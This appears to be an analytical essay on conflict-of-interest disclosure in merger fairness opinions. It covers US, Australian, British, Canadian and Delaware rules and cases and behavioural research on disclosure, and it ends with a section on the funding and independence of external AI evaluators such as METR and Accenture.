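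| Subject | Proposal, April 2006 | Final rule, October 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Other payments that depend on closing | Disclose any payment | Disclose any significant payment |
| Information from the company | List the categories the bank relied on and say whether it verified each | Describe only what the bank verified, or state that it verified nothing |
| Insiders' pay | Have a process to evaluate whether it was a factor in the opinion | State whether the opinion addresses it |
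| Outside members of the fairness committee | People who neither serve on nor advise the deal team | People who do not serve on the deal team |

NASD reversed its position on verification. In 2006 it had said that a blanket statement would not be enough, because readers should know which forecasts or expected savings the bank had accepted without checking. Two commenters wanted to drop the requirement because they thought it was unclear what "verifying" these would mean. NASD decided that a list of unverified categories would not help investors much. Commenters also persuaded it that banks lacked the expertise to judge executive pay.

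NASD had already dropped an idea it raised in 2004, that the reviewers should include people whose pay was not directly related to the deal. The final rule requires only that some reviewers come from outside the deal team, and they may still benefit if a large success fee adds to the bank's profits.

A few changes clarified or tightened the rule by requiring the bank to put its procedures in writing and to identify each material relationship in its letter. The SEC approved the rule on October 11, 2007 as NASD Rule 2290, and it took effect on December 8. FINRA later renumbered it 5150. It still covers only FINRA's members, although other firms can write fairness opinions. The law firm Davis Polk had objected that this would put members at a disadvantage, but NASD did not consider the gap a reason to leave its members' conflicts unaddressed.

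### What the company must disclose under Item 1015

The company has separate duties under Item 1015 of Regulation M-A, the SEC's disclosure requirements for mergers and acquisitions. Item 1015 covers outside reports and opinions in going-private deals, in which a company or its insiders buy out the public shareholders. It also applies to reports that companies describe in proxy statements for other mergers.

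The text, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the company to identify the adviser, outline its qualifications and "describe the method of selection". The company must also describe any material relationship it has had with the adviser in the past two years, or that both sides expect to have, and "any compensation received or to be received as a result of the relationship". If the opinion is about the price, the company must say whether it set the price itself or the adviser recommended it.

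The company must also summarize the adviser's procedures, its findings and the basis for them. The summary must include any "instructions received" from the company and any limits the company placed on the adviser's investigation. Shareholders have a right to inspect and copy the full report at the company's main offices.

These requirements fill some of the gaps in Rule 5150, which does not require a bank to explain how the company chose it or what the company told it to do. Both can matter as much as the fee. A bank might do honest work on the forecasts it received and still mislead shareholders if the company had told it to ignore a second, more pessimistic set. Shareholders might also trust a bank less if a chief executive who wants to keep a job with the buyer chose it than if independent directors did.

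The two rules also cover different relationships:

| | Rule 5150 | Item 1015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | The bank | The company |
| Relationships with the client | Yes | Yes |
| Relationships with the other side of the deal | Yes | Not unless it is an affiliate of the client |
| Relationships involving affiliates | No | Yes, for both the bank and the client |
| Pay from those relationships | Description only | Compensation received or to be received |

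NASD modelled its relationship disclosure on Item 1015 but described its own version as less specific, because it did not require figures. Suppose a seller's bank has earned $30 million over the past two years from a buyer that is not an affiliate of the seller. Rule 5150 requires the bank to disclose the relationship but not the $30 million. Item 1015 requires disclosure of compensation, but not of compensation from an unaffiliated buyer. Under these two rules, shareholders may never learn the figure, although a Delaware court might require the company to disclose more.

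### Australia's independent experts

Australian law requires an expert report for some takeovers, for example when the bidder already holds at least 30% of the target's votes or the two companies share a director. Other companies commission one by choice. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, applies the same standards to both kinds of report because shareholders will assume either is independent. Its Regulatory Guide 112, *Independence of experts* (2011, last amended in April 2026), is much stricter than Rule 5150.

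ASIC does not consider an expert independent if the fee for the report "depends in any way on the outcome of the transaction". It cites a section of Australia's Corporations Act that bars financial service providers from calling themselves independent, impartial or unbiased if they receive success fees. A company can still pay a bank a success fee for finding a buyer and negotiating the price, but it should get the expert report from someone else. ASIC also advises experts to seriously consider declining the work if they have helped the company with strategic planning, such as advice on possible takeovers.

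The guide is not a statute but ASIC's view of how the law applies, though ASIC says it will consider acting when it has concerns about an expert's independence. In practice, this comes close to banning success fees for expert reports. American regulators require only disclosure, whereas ASIC warns that disclosure may not be enough and that an expert must sometimes decline the work.

Experts who accept the work have to disclose more than American banks do. They must state the actual fee for the report, and ASIC rejects stock phrases such as "a normal professional rate". They must also disclose relationships from at least the past two years, and older ones if they were important enough.

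ASIC also recognizes that a company can influence an expert who has no success fee. In *Pivot*, a 1988 case about the Phosphate Co-operative Company, a court found that the client had shaped a report so actively that it was not a genuine expression of the expert's opinion. The guide therefore lists types of contact that ASIC is likely to treat as signs that an expert lacks independence. For example, the company may have rejected another expert after hearing how that expert would probably approach the valuation. The expert may also have discussed preliminary findings with the company, taken instructions on which methods to use, or talked about future business before finishing the report.

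The rules let a company check a draft report for factual errors, but the expert should change the analysis only if persuaded that it rests on a factual error. If the company suggests a change after seeing the full draft, and the change affects the analysis or conclusions, the report must prominently disclose the change and the reasons for it. A company that commissions two reports should send both to shareholders rather than withhold the less favorable one. The expert should deliver the signed report even if the company no longer wants it.

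ASIC makes an exception to that last rule when the deal is dropped or changes substantially, so objections that stop a deal early can remain undisclosed in Australia too. The expert also still depends on companies for future work, even if the expert and the company must not discuss it until the report is final.

### Britain's disqualified advisers

Rule 3 of Britain's Takeover Code requires the board of a company that receives a takeover offer to take independent advice on it (Takeover Panel, *The City Code on Takeovers and Mergers*, 2023). CMS Law-Now's *Clarification of Takeover Panel's approach to three Code Rules* (2002) explains that the Panel, which supervises British takeovers, does not normally regard an adviser as independent if it also advises the bidder. An American bank in that position would have to disclose the relationship, but Rule 5150 would not prevent it from writing the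 opinion.

The Code deals with success fees in a note to Rule 3.3, "Disqualified advisers", so the way an adviser is paid can affect whether it may give the required advice, as well as what it must disclose. The note restricts fee arrangements that compromise independence, which is less sweeping than Australia's position that any dependence on the outcome is unacceptable.

If the adviser cannot say whether the terms of an offer are fair and reasonable, a British board must also tell shareholders so in its circular and explain why, under the wording in the Takeover Panel's *Instrument 2023/2* (2023). The Panel expects to be consulted about the explanation beforehand.

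The Code has separate requirements for fairness opinions under Rule 16. In July 2026 the Panel proposed minor changes to the Code. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Takeover Panel consultation miscellaneous Code amendments* (2026) highlights one that would require these opinions to refer specifically to fairness "so far as shareholders are concerned", which is already the Panel's practice. American banks, by contrast, try to keep shareholders from relying on their fairness opinions.

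### Canada after InterOil

A Canadian court has gone further than Canada's regulators. In 2016 ExxonMobil agreed to buy InterOil, an energy company incorporated in Yukon, for about US$2.3 billion. The companies used a plan of arrangement, a form of merger that a court must approve as fair and reasonable. More than 80% of the shareholder votes cast were in favour, but InterOil's founder and former chief executive, Philippe Mulacek, opposed the deal in court.

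The first judge approved the deal. Lexpert's *InterOil Corporation v. Mulacek* reports that the judge found "deficient corporate governance and inadequate disclosure" but gave weight to the vote and to the rise in InterOil's share price. The Yukon Court of Appeal reversed the decision on November 4, 2016. It was troubled by the fairness opinion from Morgan Stanley, InterOil's financial adviser. According to McMillan's *Court of Appeal Overturns Approval of US$2.3 Billion Merger*, the opinion contained no analysis supporting its conclusion, and the bank's fee depended largely on the deal going ahead. The court thought the board should have hired a second adviser for a flat fee.

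The success fee was one of several problems. Mondaq's *InterOil/Exxon Plan of Arrangement* adds that the opinion did not value one of InterOil's material assets, and that the company had not told shareholders about the fee arrangement. The court gave the shareholders' approval less weight because they lacked the information they needed to decide. *InterOil* is therefore good evidence that a Canadian court may distrust a conflicted opinion, but it does not show that the court would have blocked the deal over the fee alone. Rule 5150 would have required the bank to disclose that the fee was contingent, but not to supply the missing analysis.

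The companies returned with an amended deal and a flat-fee opinion, and the Yukon Supreme Court approved the deal on March 1, 2017. According to Davies' *InterOil Take 2*, Justice Veale also set a general standard that plans of arrangement need a detailed opinion from an independent, reputable expert working for a fixed fee. Mondaq's *Implications of InterOil* quotes him as saying it was "not acceptable" to proceed with an opinion "in any way tied to the success of the arrangement".

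This is the clearest ban on success fees in the North American rules, but it applies only to opinions supporting plans of arrangement before the Yukon court, and judges elsewhere in Canada do not have to follow it. The company can still pay its main adviser a success fee, and keep the benefits of that fee in the negotiations, if it pays a different firm to write the opinion.

Canada's provincial regulators chose disclosure. In Staff Notice 61-302, the CSA (2017), the umbrella body for the country's securities regulators, published the views of staff in five provinces on deals that raise substantive concerns about the protection of minority shareholders, such as a bid by an insider. The notice does not forbid success fees or require a fairness opinion. Bennett Jones' *CSA Provide Guidance on Review of Material Conflict of Interest Transactions* notes that the notice is not binding, though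 staff review these deals while they are under way and can seek an order to halt one.

If a board does obtain an opinion, the notice says the company should disclose whether the adviser receives a flat fee, a fee that depends on delivering the final opinion, or a fee that depends on completing the deal. Rule 5150's items on contingent pay, by contrast, cover only money that depends on completion, so they would not clearly cover an opinion fee that the bank earns only by finding the price fair.

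The company should also explain how the board took the fee arrangement into account when it considered the advice. The board then has to do more than pass on the bank's disclosure for shareholders to interpret, although it could still write a bland paragraph saying that it considered the matter.

Finally, the notice states that if a board asks for a fairness opinion and the adviser is unable or unwilling to give one, the company should publish the adviser's reasons and explain how the board responded to them. Rule 5150 requires a bank to disclose its conflicts only when it issues an opinion, so an American bank that refuses has nothing to disclose under that rule.

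## How disclosure is enforced and what it achieves

Shareholders learn about a bank's conflicts from the company's proxy statement. Neither the bank nor the company has much reason to volunteer facts that would make the opinion look weak, so a disclosure rule depends on someone checking for omissions. In the United States, the SEC and FINRA do some of the checking, and shareholders who sue in Delaware do much of the rest. Their lawsuits have produced more detail about bankers' conflicts than FINRA Rule 5150 requires.

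### Stopping the vote

Directors of a Delaware company who ask shareholders to approve a deal must disclose all the material information they control. A fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not have changed the vote. A shareholder who thinks the proxy statement leaves out such a fact can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to halt the vote. The shareholder must show that the claim will probably succeed, that the harm would be hard to repair later, and that halting the vote would do more good than harm.

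For example, Qualcomm agreed to buy Atheros, a wireless chip designer, for $45 a share, or $3.1 billion, and Atheros shareholders were due to vote on March 7, 2011. The proxy statement said that Atheros's bank, Qatalyst, would receive a "customary fee", with a portion due for the opinion and a "substantial portion" due on completion. It did not disclose the fee's size or that about 98% of it depended on the deal closing. Motley Rice's *Shareholder Vote Rescheduled to March 18, 2011*, a notice from one of the law firms that brought the case, puts the fee at $24 million. Qatalyst would have earned only about $480,000 of that if the deal failed.

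The statement told shareholders that the fee was contingent, which is all that Rule 5150 requires a bank to disclose about it. In *In re Atheros Communications, Inc. Shareholder Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Noble (2011) decided that this was not enough. He accepted that success fees are routine and declined to name a percentage at which disclosure becomes compulsory. But he thought that shareholders deciding how far to trust the opinion would want to know that the contingent part of the fee was roughly 50 times the rest. On March 4 he stopped the vote until Atheros disclosed the amount of the fee and the percentage that was contingent. The company also had to disclose when its chief executive, who was negotiating the price, had learned that Qualcomm intended to employ him.

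The shareholders lost their other arguments, which were that the board should have approached more buyers and that Qatalyst should have used the company's own forecasts, which they believed would have given a value of $64 a share. Noble found the board's process reasonable and treated the complaint about forecasts as a disagreement over valuation, which cannot support a disclosure claim. Shareholders can use such a claim to find out how a bank did its work and what it stands to earn, but not to make it do the work differently. The vote took place eleven days late, and Qualcomm completed the purchase at the same $45.

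Companies can still often be vague about contingent fees. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Post Closing Merger* describes a later lawsuit over a $3.6 million fee, in which the proxy statement again said only that a "substantial portion" was contingent. The court distinguished the case from Atheros and did not require the company to disclose the percentage. Companies therefore know that they must disclose an extreme ratio, but they don't know what ratio counts as extreme.

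### When the board does not know either

The Atheros board knew Qatalyst's fee because it had negotiated it. In other cases the bank withheld information from its own client, so the company could not have disclosed it to shareholders.

In 2010 the food company Del Monte agreed to sell itself to a group of private equity firms led by KKR for $19 a share. Its bank, Barclays, had secretly paired KKR with another bidder, although the bidders had signed agreements not to team up without Del Monte's permission. Barclays also wanted to lend the buyers money for the deal, and it got the board's consent before the two sides had agreed on a price. Because the loan gave Barclays a conflict of interest, Del Monte paid a second bank $3 million for another fairness opinion. In February 2011 the Court of Chancery delayed the shareholder vote by 20 days and suspended the contract terms that discouraged rival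 offers, but no one made a better offer. Del Monte and Barclays later paid $89.4 million to settle the case.

A year later the same court considered the sale of El Paso, a pipeline company, to its competitor Kinder Morgan for about $21 billion. El Paso's longtime adviser, Goldman Sachs, owned 19% of Kinder Morgan, a stake worth about $4 billion. The board knew this and hired Morgan Stanley as a second adviser, but Morgan Stanley would earn its $35 million fee only if El Paso chose the merger over a plan to split in two. The board did not know that Goldman's lead banker personally owned about $340,000 of Kinder Morgan shares. The court thought the shareholders would probably prove that the conflicts had tainted the sale, but it let the vote go ahead because there was no other bidder and an injunction might have lost shareholders an offer well above the market price. The parties settled for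 $110 million.

The two cases show the limits of stopping a shareholder vote. A judge can order a company to disclose a missing fact within days, but by then nobody can redo the negotiations using an adviser who wanted a higher price. Shareholders usually have to choose between the deal on offer and no deal.

#### Damages against a bank

A court can also order the bank to pay damages. In the leading case, *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Joanna Jervis* (Justice Valihura, 2015), the Delaware Supreme Court reviewed the 2011 sale of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company. A committee of the board hired RBC as its main adviser in December 2010, with Moelis as a second. At the time, EMS, the parent of Rural/Metro's largest competitor, was also for sale. RBC's bankers reasoned that firms bidding for EMS would be interested in Rural/Metro too, and would give RBC a share of the lending on EMS if RBC controlled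 access to Rural/Metro. One banker called the EMS deal "the most important fee event opportunity we have in healthcare".

RBC hoped to earn up to $60.1 million from the two deals, including as much as $55 million for lending, more than ten times its advisory fee. The committee knew that RBC wanted to lend to whoever bought Rural/Metro, and the engagement letter allowed it, but RBC did not say that it was using the sale to win work on EMS. It timed the auction to run alongside the EMS auction, although several bidders warned that they would struggle to do both at once. Later, while negotiating the price with the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, RBC was also asking Warburg for a role in lending the money.

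The conflict also affected the valuation. RBC based part of its analysis on 2010 earnings of $69.8 million, which it described as a consensus of Wall Street analysts. The figure was actually the company's reported result, without the usual adjustment for one-off costs. Elsewhere, the proxy statement gave an adjusted figure of $76.8 million. The lower number made Warburg's offer look better. The board received the valuation on the day it approved the sale and did not know that RBC had altered it.

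Warburg paid $17.25 a share, and the trial court later valued the shares at $21.42. The $4.17 difference came to $91.3 million for the class of shareholders. The court held RBC responsible for 83% of that, or $75.8 million plus interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the award. Moelis had already settled for $5 million and the individual defendants for $6.6 million.

RBC argued that shareholders had been told enough, because the proxy statement disclosed that RBC had permission to offer loans to buyers and a press release had named it as a lender in the EMS deal. Valihura rejected this because a company that discloses part of a matter has to give a full and fair account of it. Readers who are told that a bank might develop a conflict do not learn that the bank has been acting on one. The second opinion from Moelis, whose pay also depended on the deal closing, did not persuade her either.

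Shearman & Sterling (2015), a law firm, notes that this was the first time Delaware's highest court had held a financial adviser liable for helping a board breach its duty of care. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but the exemption does not cover banks, which the firm says can increase a bank's share of the damages.

Few shareholders will be able to repeat the result. They have to prove that the bank knowingly took part in the directors' breach, so a lazy or generous fairness opinion would not be enough. Valihura describes such a claim as "among the most difficult to prove". RBC lost because its own emails showed that it had misled its client. The trial judge had called financial advisers gatekeepers, but Valihura refused to adopt the term. In her view, a bank's duties come mainly from its contract, and it is not liable merely because it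 failed to stop directors from making a careless decision.

The court has since been strict about what an accused helper must have known. In *Mindbody* (2024) and *Columbia Pipeline* (2025), it overturned judgments against buyers because the shareholders had not proved that the buyers knowingly assisted a breach. Claims against banks can still survive a motion to dismiss. The *Annual Survey of Judicial Developments* (2025) includes a case over the sale of Foundation Building Materials in which the Court of Chancery allowed such a claim against a financial adviser to proceed.

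RBC's damages were larger than the fees it had hoped for, but that may not be enough to deter another bank. Suppose a bank could gain $60.1 million by concealment and would have to pay $75.8 million in damages if caught. It would expect to lose money only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 79%. The true break-even point is probably lower, because a bank also risks its reputation and might earn some of those fees honestly. Berger and colleagues report that the SEC fined RBC only $2.5 million for its part in the misleading proxy statement, about 4% of the fees it had hoped to earn.

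### Why directors want an informed vote

Delaware also rewards companies for disclosing. In *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that when a company has no conflicted controlling shareholder, and a majority of disinterested shareholders approve its sale freely and with full information, judges will apply the business judgment rule. Under that rule, they presume that the directors acted properly, so later claims for damages usually fail. But as in *Van Gorkom*, the vote gives no protection if the board left out material facts.

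Directors therefore have a strong reason to find out about their bank's conflicts and disclose them in the proxy statement, because omitting one fact can remove the protection they get from the whole vote. Once the company has described a conflict and a majority has approved the deal, shareholders mostly lose the right to sue over that conflict, even if they voted no or never read the document. The rule makes sense if shareholders can use the information to judge the deal, but otherwise disclosure protects the directors more than the shareholders.

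The conditions for the lenient standard are stricter when a controlling shareholder buys out everyone else. Potter Anderson's *City of Dearborn Police and Fire Revised Ret. Sys. v. Brookfield* explains the test, which comes from the 2014 *MFW* decision. The controller must agree at the outset that the deal needs approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the minority shareholders, who must be fully informed and not coerced.

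In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court twice found that shareholders had a case because companies had disclosed too little about their advisers. The first case concerned TerraForm, a solar and wind power company whose controlling shareholder, the Brookfield group, bought the rest of it in 2020. The lower court had dismissed the shareholders' claim before trial, so Valihura (2024), in *City of Dearborn Police and Fire Revised Retirement System v. Brookfield*, had to take their allegations as true. They alleged that Morgan Stanley, which advised the independent committee, and its affiliates held a $470 million stake in Brookfield companies. In the previous two years the bank had earned between $65 million and $90 million from Brookfield and between $5 million and $15 million from TerraForm. Its $13 million fee depended entirely on the deal.

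The shareholders also alleged that the committee never asked Morgan Stanley to disclose its conflicts. In its engagement letter, the bank confirmed only that it was not doing, and in the past two years had not done, any material work directly for Brookfield that paid it more than $100,000. The committee's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, said it had no conflict that would affect its work, although it was advising Brookfield on another investment at the time. Valihura called the lower court's decision a close call but reversed it, because the minority shareholders had voted without adequate information about these ties. The court considered what a shareholder would want to know, even though a banker could honestly regard the $470 million stake as unimportant because it is a small part of what Morgan Stanley owns.

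The second decision came five weeks later and concerned Inovalon, a healthcare software company that a private equity group had bought. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Holds Proxy Disclosures Deficient* (2024) reports that the court again reversed a dismissal because of undisclosed adviser conflicts. One problem was that the proxy statement said one of the committee's banks "may" provide services to members of the buying group, when the bank was already doing so. In both cases the companies lost the protection of the vote and the lawsuits could go ahead, although neither decision found that the price was too low or that a bank had given bad advice.

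Delaware's legislature then made that protection easier to obtain. Senate Bill 21, enacted in March 2025, lets most deals with a controlling shareholder qualify with either an independent committee's approval or an informed shareholder vote. The vote is also easier to win, because the law requires a majority of the votes disinterested shareholders cast, whereas *MFW* required a majority of all the shares they owned. A company that relies on its committee no longer risks losing the protection if its proxy statement omits a banker's conflict. Buyouts of the remaining shareholders, such as those of TerraForm and Inovalon, still need both approvals, but shareholders in other controlled deals have lost one of their best means of making companies disclose bankers' conflicts.

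### What regulators add

Most deals never produce a court opinion, so the cases provide little information about ordinary disclosures. Berger and colleagues studied ordinary disclosures in a November 2025 version of their paper. They randomly sampled 900 deals for US public companies between 2000 and 2015, and had 549 left after dropping those with missing data or no identifiable conflict.

Eight trained coders read the filings and scored each one on its disclosure of contingent fees and material relationships. A filing could earn three points for contingent fees, one each for the dollar amount, the structure of the fee and enough detail to compare the advice fee with the opinion fee. It could earn three more for material relationships, one each for the nature of past ties, any future arrangements and the fees from past work. The researchers divided the total by six, so each additional detail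 raises the score by about 0.17.

The SEC required companies to disclose conflicts of interest in fairness opinions for mergers but not for tender offers, in which the buyer asks shareholders directly to sell their shares. FINRA's rule, which took effect at the end of 2007, covered both. Researchers could therefore compare four groups: mergers and tender offers, each before and after FINRA's rule.

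| | Before FINRA's rule | After FINRA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tender offers | Neither regulator | FINRA only |
| Mergers | SEC only | SEC and FINRA |

Each regulator seemed to help when it worked alone. Compared with filings under neither regulator, scores were 0.158 higher under the SEC, about one extra detail per filing, and 0.476 higher under FINRA, nearly three extra details. Where the SEC was already in charge, adding FINRA raised scores by 0.295. But after 2007, filings under both regulators scored 0.049 lower than filings under FINRA alone. Berger and colleagues think the two regulators do different jobs. FINRA makes banks tell their clients about conflicts and the SEC makes companies pass that information on, so adding FINRA gives companies better information to pass on. But FINRA may leave some of the work to the SEC when both are watching.

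A 2023 draft of the paper reached a simpler conclusion, that a second regulator makes the first less effective. In that version, Berger and colleagues looked at both how often and how well companies disclosed conflicts. The newer results support that conclusion only when the SEC is added to FINRA, where the effect is less than a third of one detail and only marginally significant. The effect was clearer in months when the SEC was not busy with other filings, as we would expect if FINRA relaxes when it expects the SEC to be thorough. It is still too small to justify having only one regulator.

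The benefit of FINRA's rule is larger but also uncertain. Only about a fifth of the 549 deals were tender offers, so the estimate for FINRA alone comes from roughly a hundred deals before and after a single date. Berger and colleagues also measure the effects more cautiously, counting only the variation that remains after accounting for other differences between deals. On that measure, the SEC's effect is 6% of a standard deviation and FINRA's is 12%.

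The score also rewards companies for giving dollar amounts, which Rule 5150 does not require. Delaware's courts were asking for more detail about bankers' fees in the same period. In *Crawford* (2007), the Court of Chancery said that companies had to disclose specifically when a significant part of a banker's fee depended on approval of the deal, and *Atheros* followed in 2011. Some of the improvement that appears to come from FINRA may therefore have come from fear of such lawsuits. The researchers did find a stronger FINRA effect in industries where lawsuits are common, which they interpret as a sign that boards under legal pressure pass on more of what their banks tell them. That would mean the rule and the courts' decisions complement each other.

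Neither regulator appears to do much public enforcement of its rules. The SEC has about 30 days to review a merger filing, and conflicts are one of many subjects it reviews. The legal scholar Andrew Tuch, whose work Berger and colleagues cite, examined FINRA's public enforcement actions between January 2008 and June 2013. He found none against investment bankers for their work on mergers, although Del Monte and El Paso both fell in that period. FINRA may have dealt with some cases privately.

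### What advisers and readers do after disclosure

Better disclosure is only useful if it leads to better decisions, and in a well-known experiment disclosure made decisions worse. For *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for an accurate answer. Each had an adviser who could examine the jar closely and knew that the coins were worth between $10 and $30.

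Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers told only half of the estimators in the second group how their adviser was paid. The average results, to the nearest dollar, were as follows.

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
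| High guess, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, guessing about $6 below the suggestion rather than $3. But the suggestions had risen by $4, so their guesses ended up about $1 higher than without disclosure. With disclosure, the advisers earned more and the estimators earned less.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may inflate a suggestion because they expect the client to discount it. They may also feel less guilty about biased advice once they have warned the client. The estimators knew the direction of the bias in the advice but not its size, and a number that people have already heard tends to influence them even when they distrust it. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers reported further experiments in which disclosure led advisers to give more biased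 advice.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more obliged to follow the advice. Rejecting it could look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or refusing to help the adviser earn a fee. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, or when they had a chance to change their minds.

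Other experiments have given milder or better results. The title of Ismayilov and Potters's 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*, sums up its finding. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure curbed biased advice when investors could also pay to punish the adviser. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could make advice less biased in professions with a strong norm of putting clients first. Advisers in the coin experiment had no such norm, no reputation to protect and no risk of a lawsuit.

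Advisers may also respond to disclosure requirements by avoiding the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with their client's interests. The advisers were more likely to decline it if they would have to disclose it. Advisers in the coin experiment could not decline their incentives, because the researchers assigned them.

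Evidence from a real market suggests that advisers can avoid disclosure and still have a conflict of interest. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. When a new rule made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended that type less often and steered customers towards other high-commission policies that the rule did not cover. Rule 5150's catch-all for other significant payments partly guards against such switching.

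### When disclosure is likely to work

Shareholders voting on a merger are in some respects better placed than the volunteers. They read about the bank's conflict in a document from the company, not from the banker, and they have weeks to decide in private. Sah and colleagues found less pressure to comply under these conditions. Directors are more exposed to that pressure, since they hear the opinion from bankers they may have worked with for months.

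But a fairness opinion is harder to discount than a guess about a coin jar. The bank says that the price is fair, and a shareholder can't subtract a few dollars from that. The shareholder can only treat the opinion as weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how likely this bank would be to call a bad price fair.

Suppose that half of all proposed prices are fair and that every bank approves those. Careful banks also approve 20% of the unfair prices, and badly conflicted banks approve 90% of them. A price is then 83% likely to be fair if a careful bank approves it, but only 53% likely if a badly conflicted bank does, which is barely above the 50% a shareholder could have assumed without an opinion. If half the banks are of each kind and all their opinions contain the same sentence about a contingent fee, the shareholder cannot tell the banks apart, and any approved price is 65% likely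 to be fair.

Disclosure is useful to this reader only if it lets them tell the two kinds of bank apart. A ratio of 50 to 1 or a $470 million stake might do that, but the phrase "a substantial portion" will not. Makhija and Narayanan found that contingent fees made no difference to shareholders' reactions. We would expect this result if most letters look alike, but also if shareholders had decided that the fees do not matter, and we cannot tell from their study which explanation is right.

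The information is most useful to someone who can still choose another adviser. When Rural/Metro's committee interviewed banks in December 2010, Moelis said it would not try to lend to the bidders, and Houlihan Lokey was also a candidate. If RBC had explained its plans for EMS then, the committee could have hired one of the others as its main adviser or told RBC to stay out of the EMS deal. By the time the shareholders received the proxy statement, they could only accept $17.25 a share or reject it.

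## How AI evaluators are paid and what else they depend on

FINRA wrote Rule 5150 largely to address success fees, which AI evaluators may rarely receive. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment for an outside assessment depend on the results. A developer can still influence an evaluator by offering future work, free tokens or office space, and by deciding who gets to examine its unreleased models. Some evaluators also do other business with the developer, or share investors, donors or former colleagues with it.

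### Fees from developers

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators in money, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. Those who accept earn the same amount whatever they find, like a bank that receives an opinion fee but no success fee.

They may still worry about the next job. If continued work with a developer is worth V to an evaluator, an unfavourable report has an expected cost of

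V × (p − q)

where p is the chance that the developer invites the evaluator back after a favourable report, and q is the chance after an unfavourable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is $6 million, p is 90% and q is 60%. The unfavourable report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.8 million. If the fee for the current job is $500,000, the evaluator has more than three times that sum at stake, and none of it appears in the contract. With a developer that takes criticism well, so that q is 85%, the expected cost falls to $300,000.

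Like AI evaluators, banks paid flat fees hope for repeat business, but they have many more potential clients. METR names five developers with which it has run pilot risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An evaluator that specializes in the most advanced models can't easily replace one of these companies if they fall out.

Outsiders may have trouble learning what an evaluator earns. OpenAI has published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its contracts, and one of them treats "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential. An evaluator bound by that clause would apparently need OpenAI's permission to disclose its own fee. Outsiders also can't tell from OpenAI's general payment policy which evaluators took money. For GPT-5, OpenAI drew on METR's time horizon tests and on a virology test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological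 threats. METR takes no fees from developers. OpenAI's policy is consistent with SecureBio having taken a fee, credits or nothing.

### METR's donations and free tokens

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering.

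Most of METR's income comes from donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also supported it, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money from other sources, METR does not need a developer's fee to survive.

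Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are worth cash because they are the main product developers sell. In Gyges's view, an evaluator that refuses money but accepts millions of dollars' worth of tokens may have a reasonable ethical position, but it is not independent.

The objection is right that free tokens save METR money. If they were worth $5 million, for example, that would be about 7% of the $71 million, so METR could probably pay for them itself and end this dependence on developers, though it would have less money for other work. But no customer can buy tokens for an unreleased model, so METR would still depend on the developer for access, which its donors cannot supply.

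The practice goes back to METR's early work. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* includes a statement from METR's website that developers provided compute credits while METR was piloting what it called informal evaluation procedures. In-kind support has since grown. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving METR staff employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six of them into its offices and supplied equipment and workspace. METR has about 35 employees by Gyges's count, so roughly a sixth of its staff are now embedded at a company it assesses.

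METR could easily afford its own desks and laptops, but the effect of sharing an office is harder to measure. An evaluator who spends months among a developer's staff might come to trust them, much as a banker comes to believe in a deal after months of work on it. But the evaluator also sees things that the developer would not have thought to send to an outsider.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

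Anthropic pays some of its evaluators. In September 2026 it chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, an Accenture business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find their weaknesses, testing safeguards and checking whether models behave as their developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

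In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although Anthropic said in its announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc. Anthropic lists the firm in its Claude Partner Network, a group of consultancies that help businesses adopt Claude, and says it is investing in programs and funding to support these partners.

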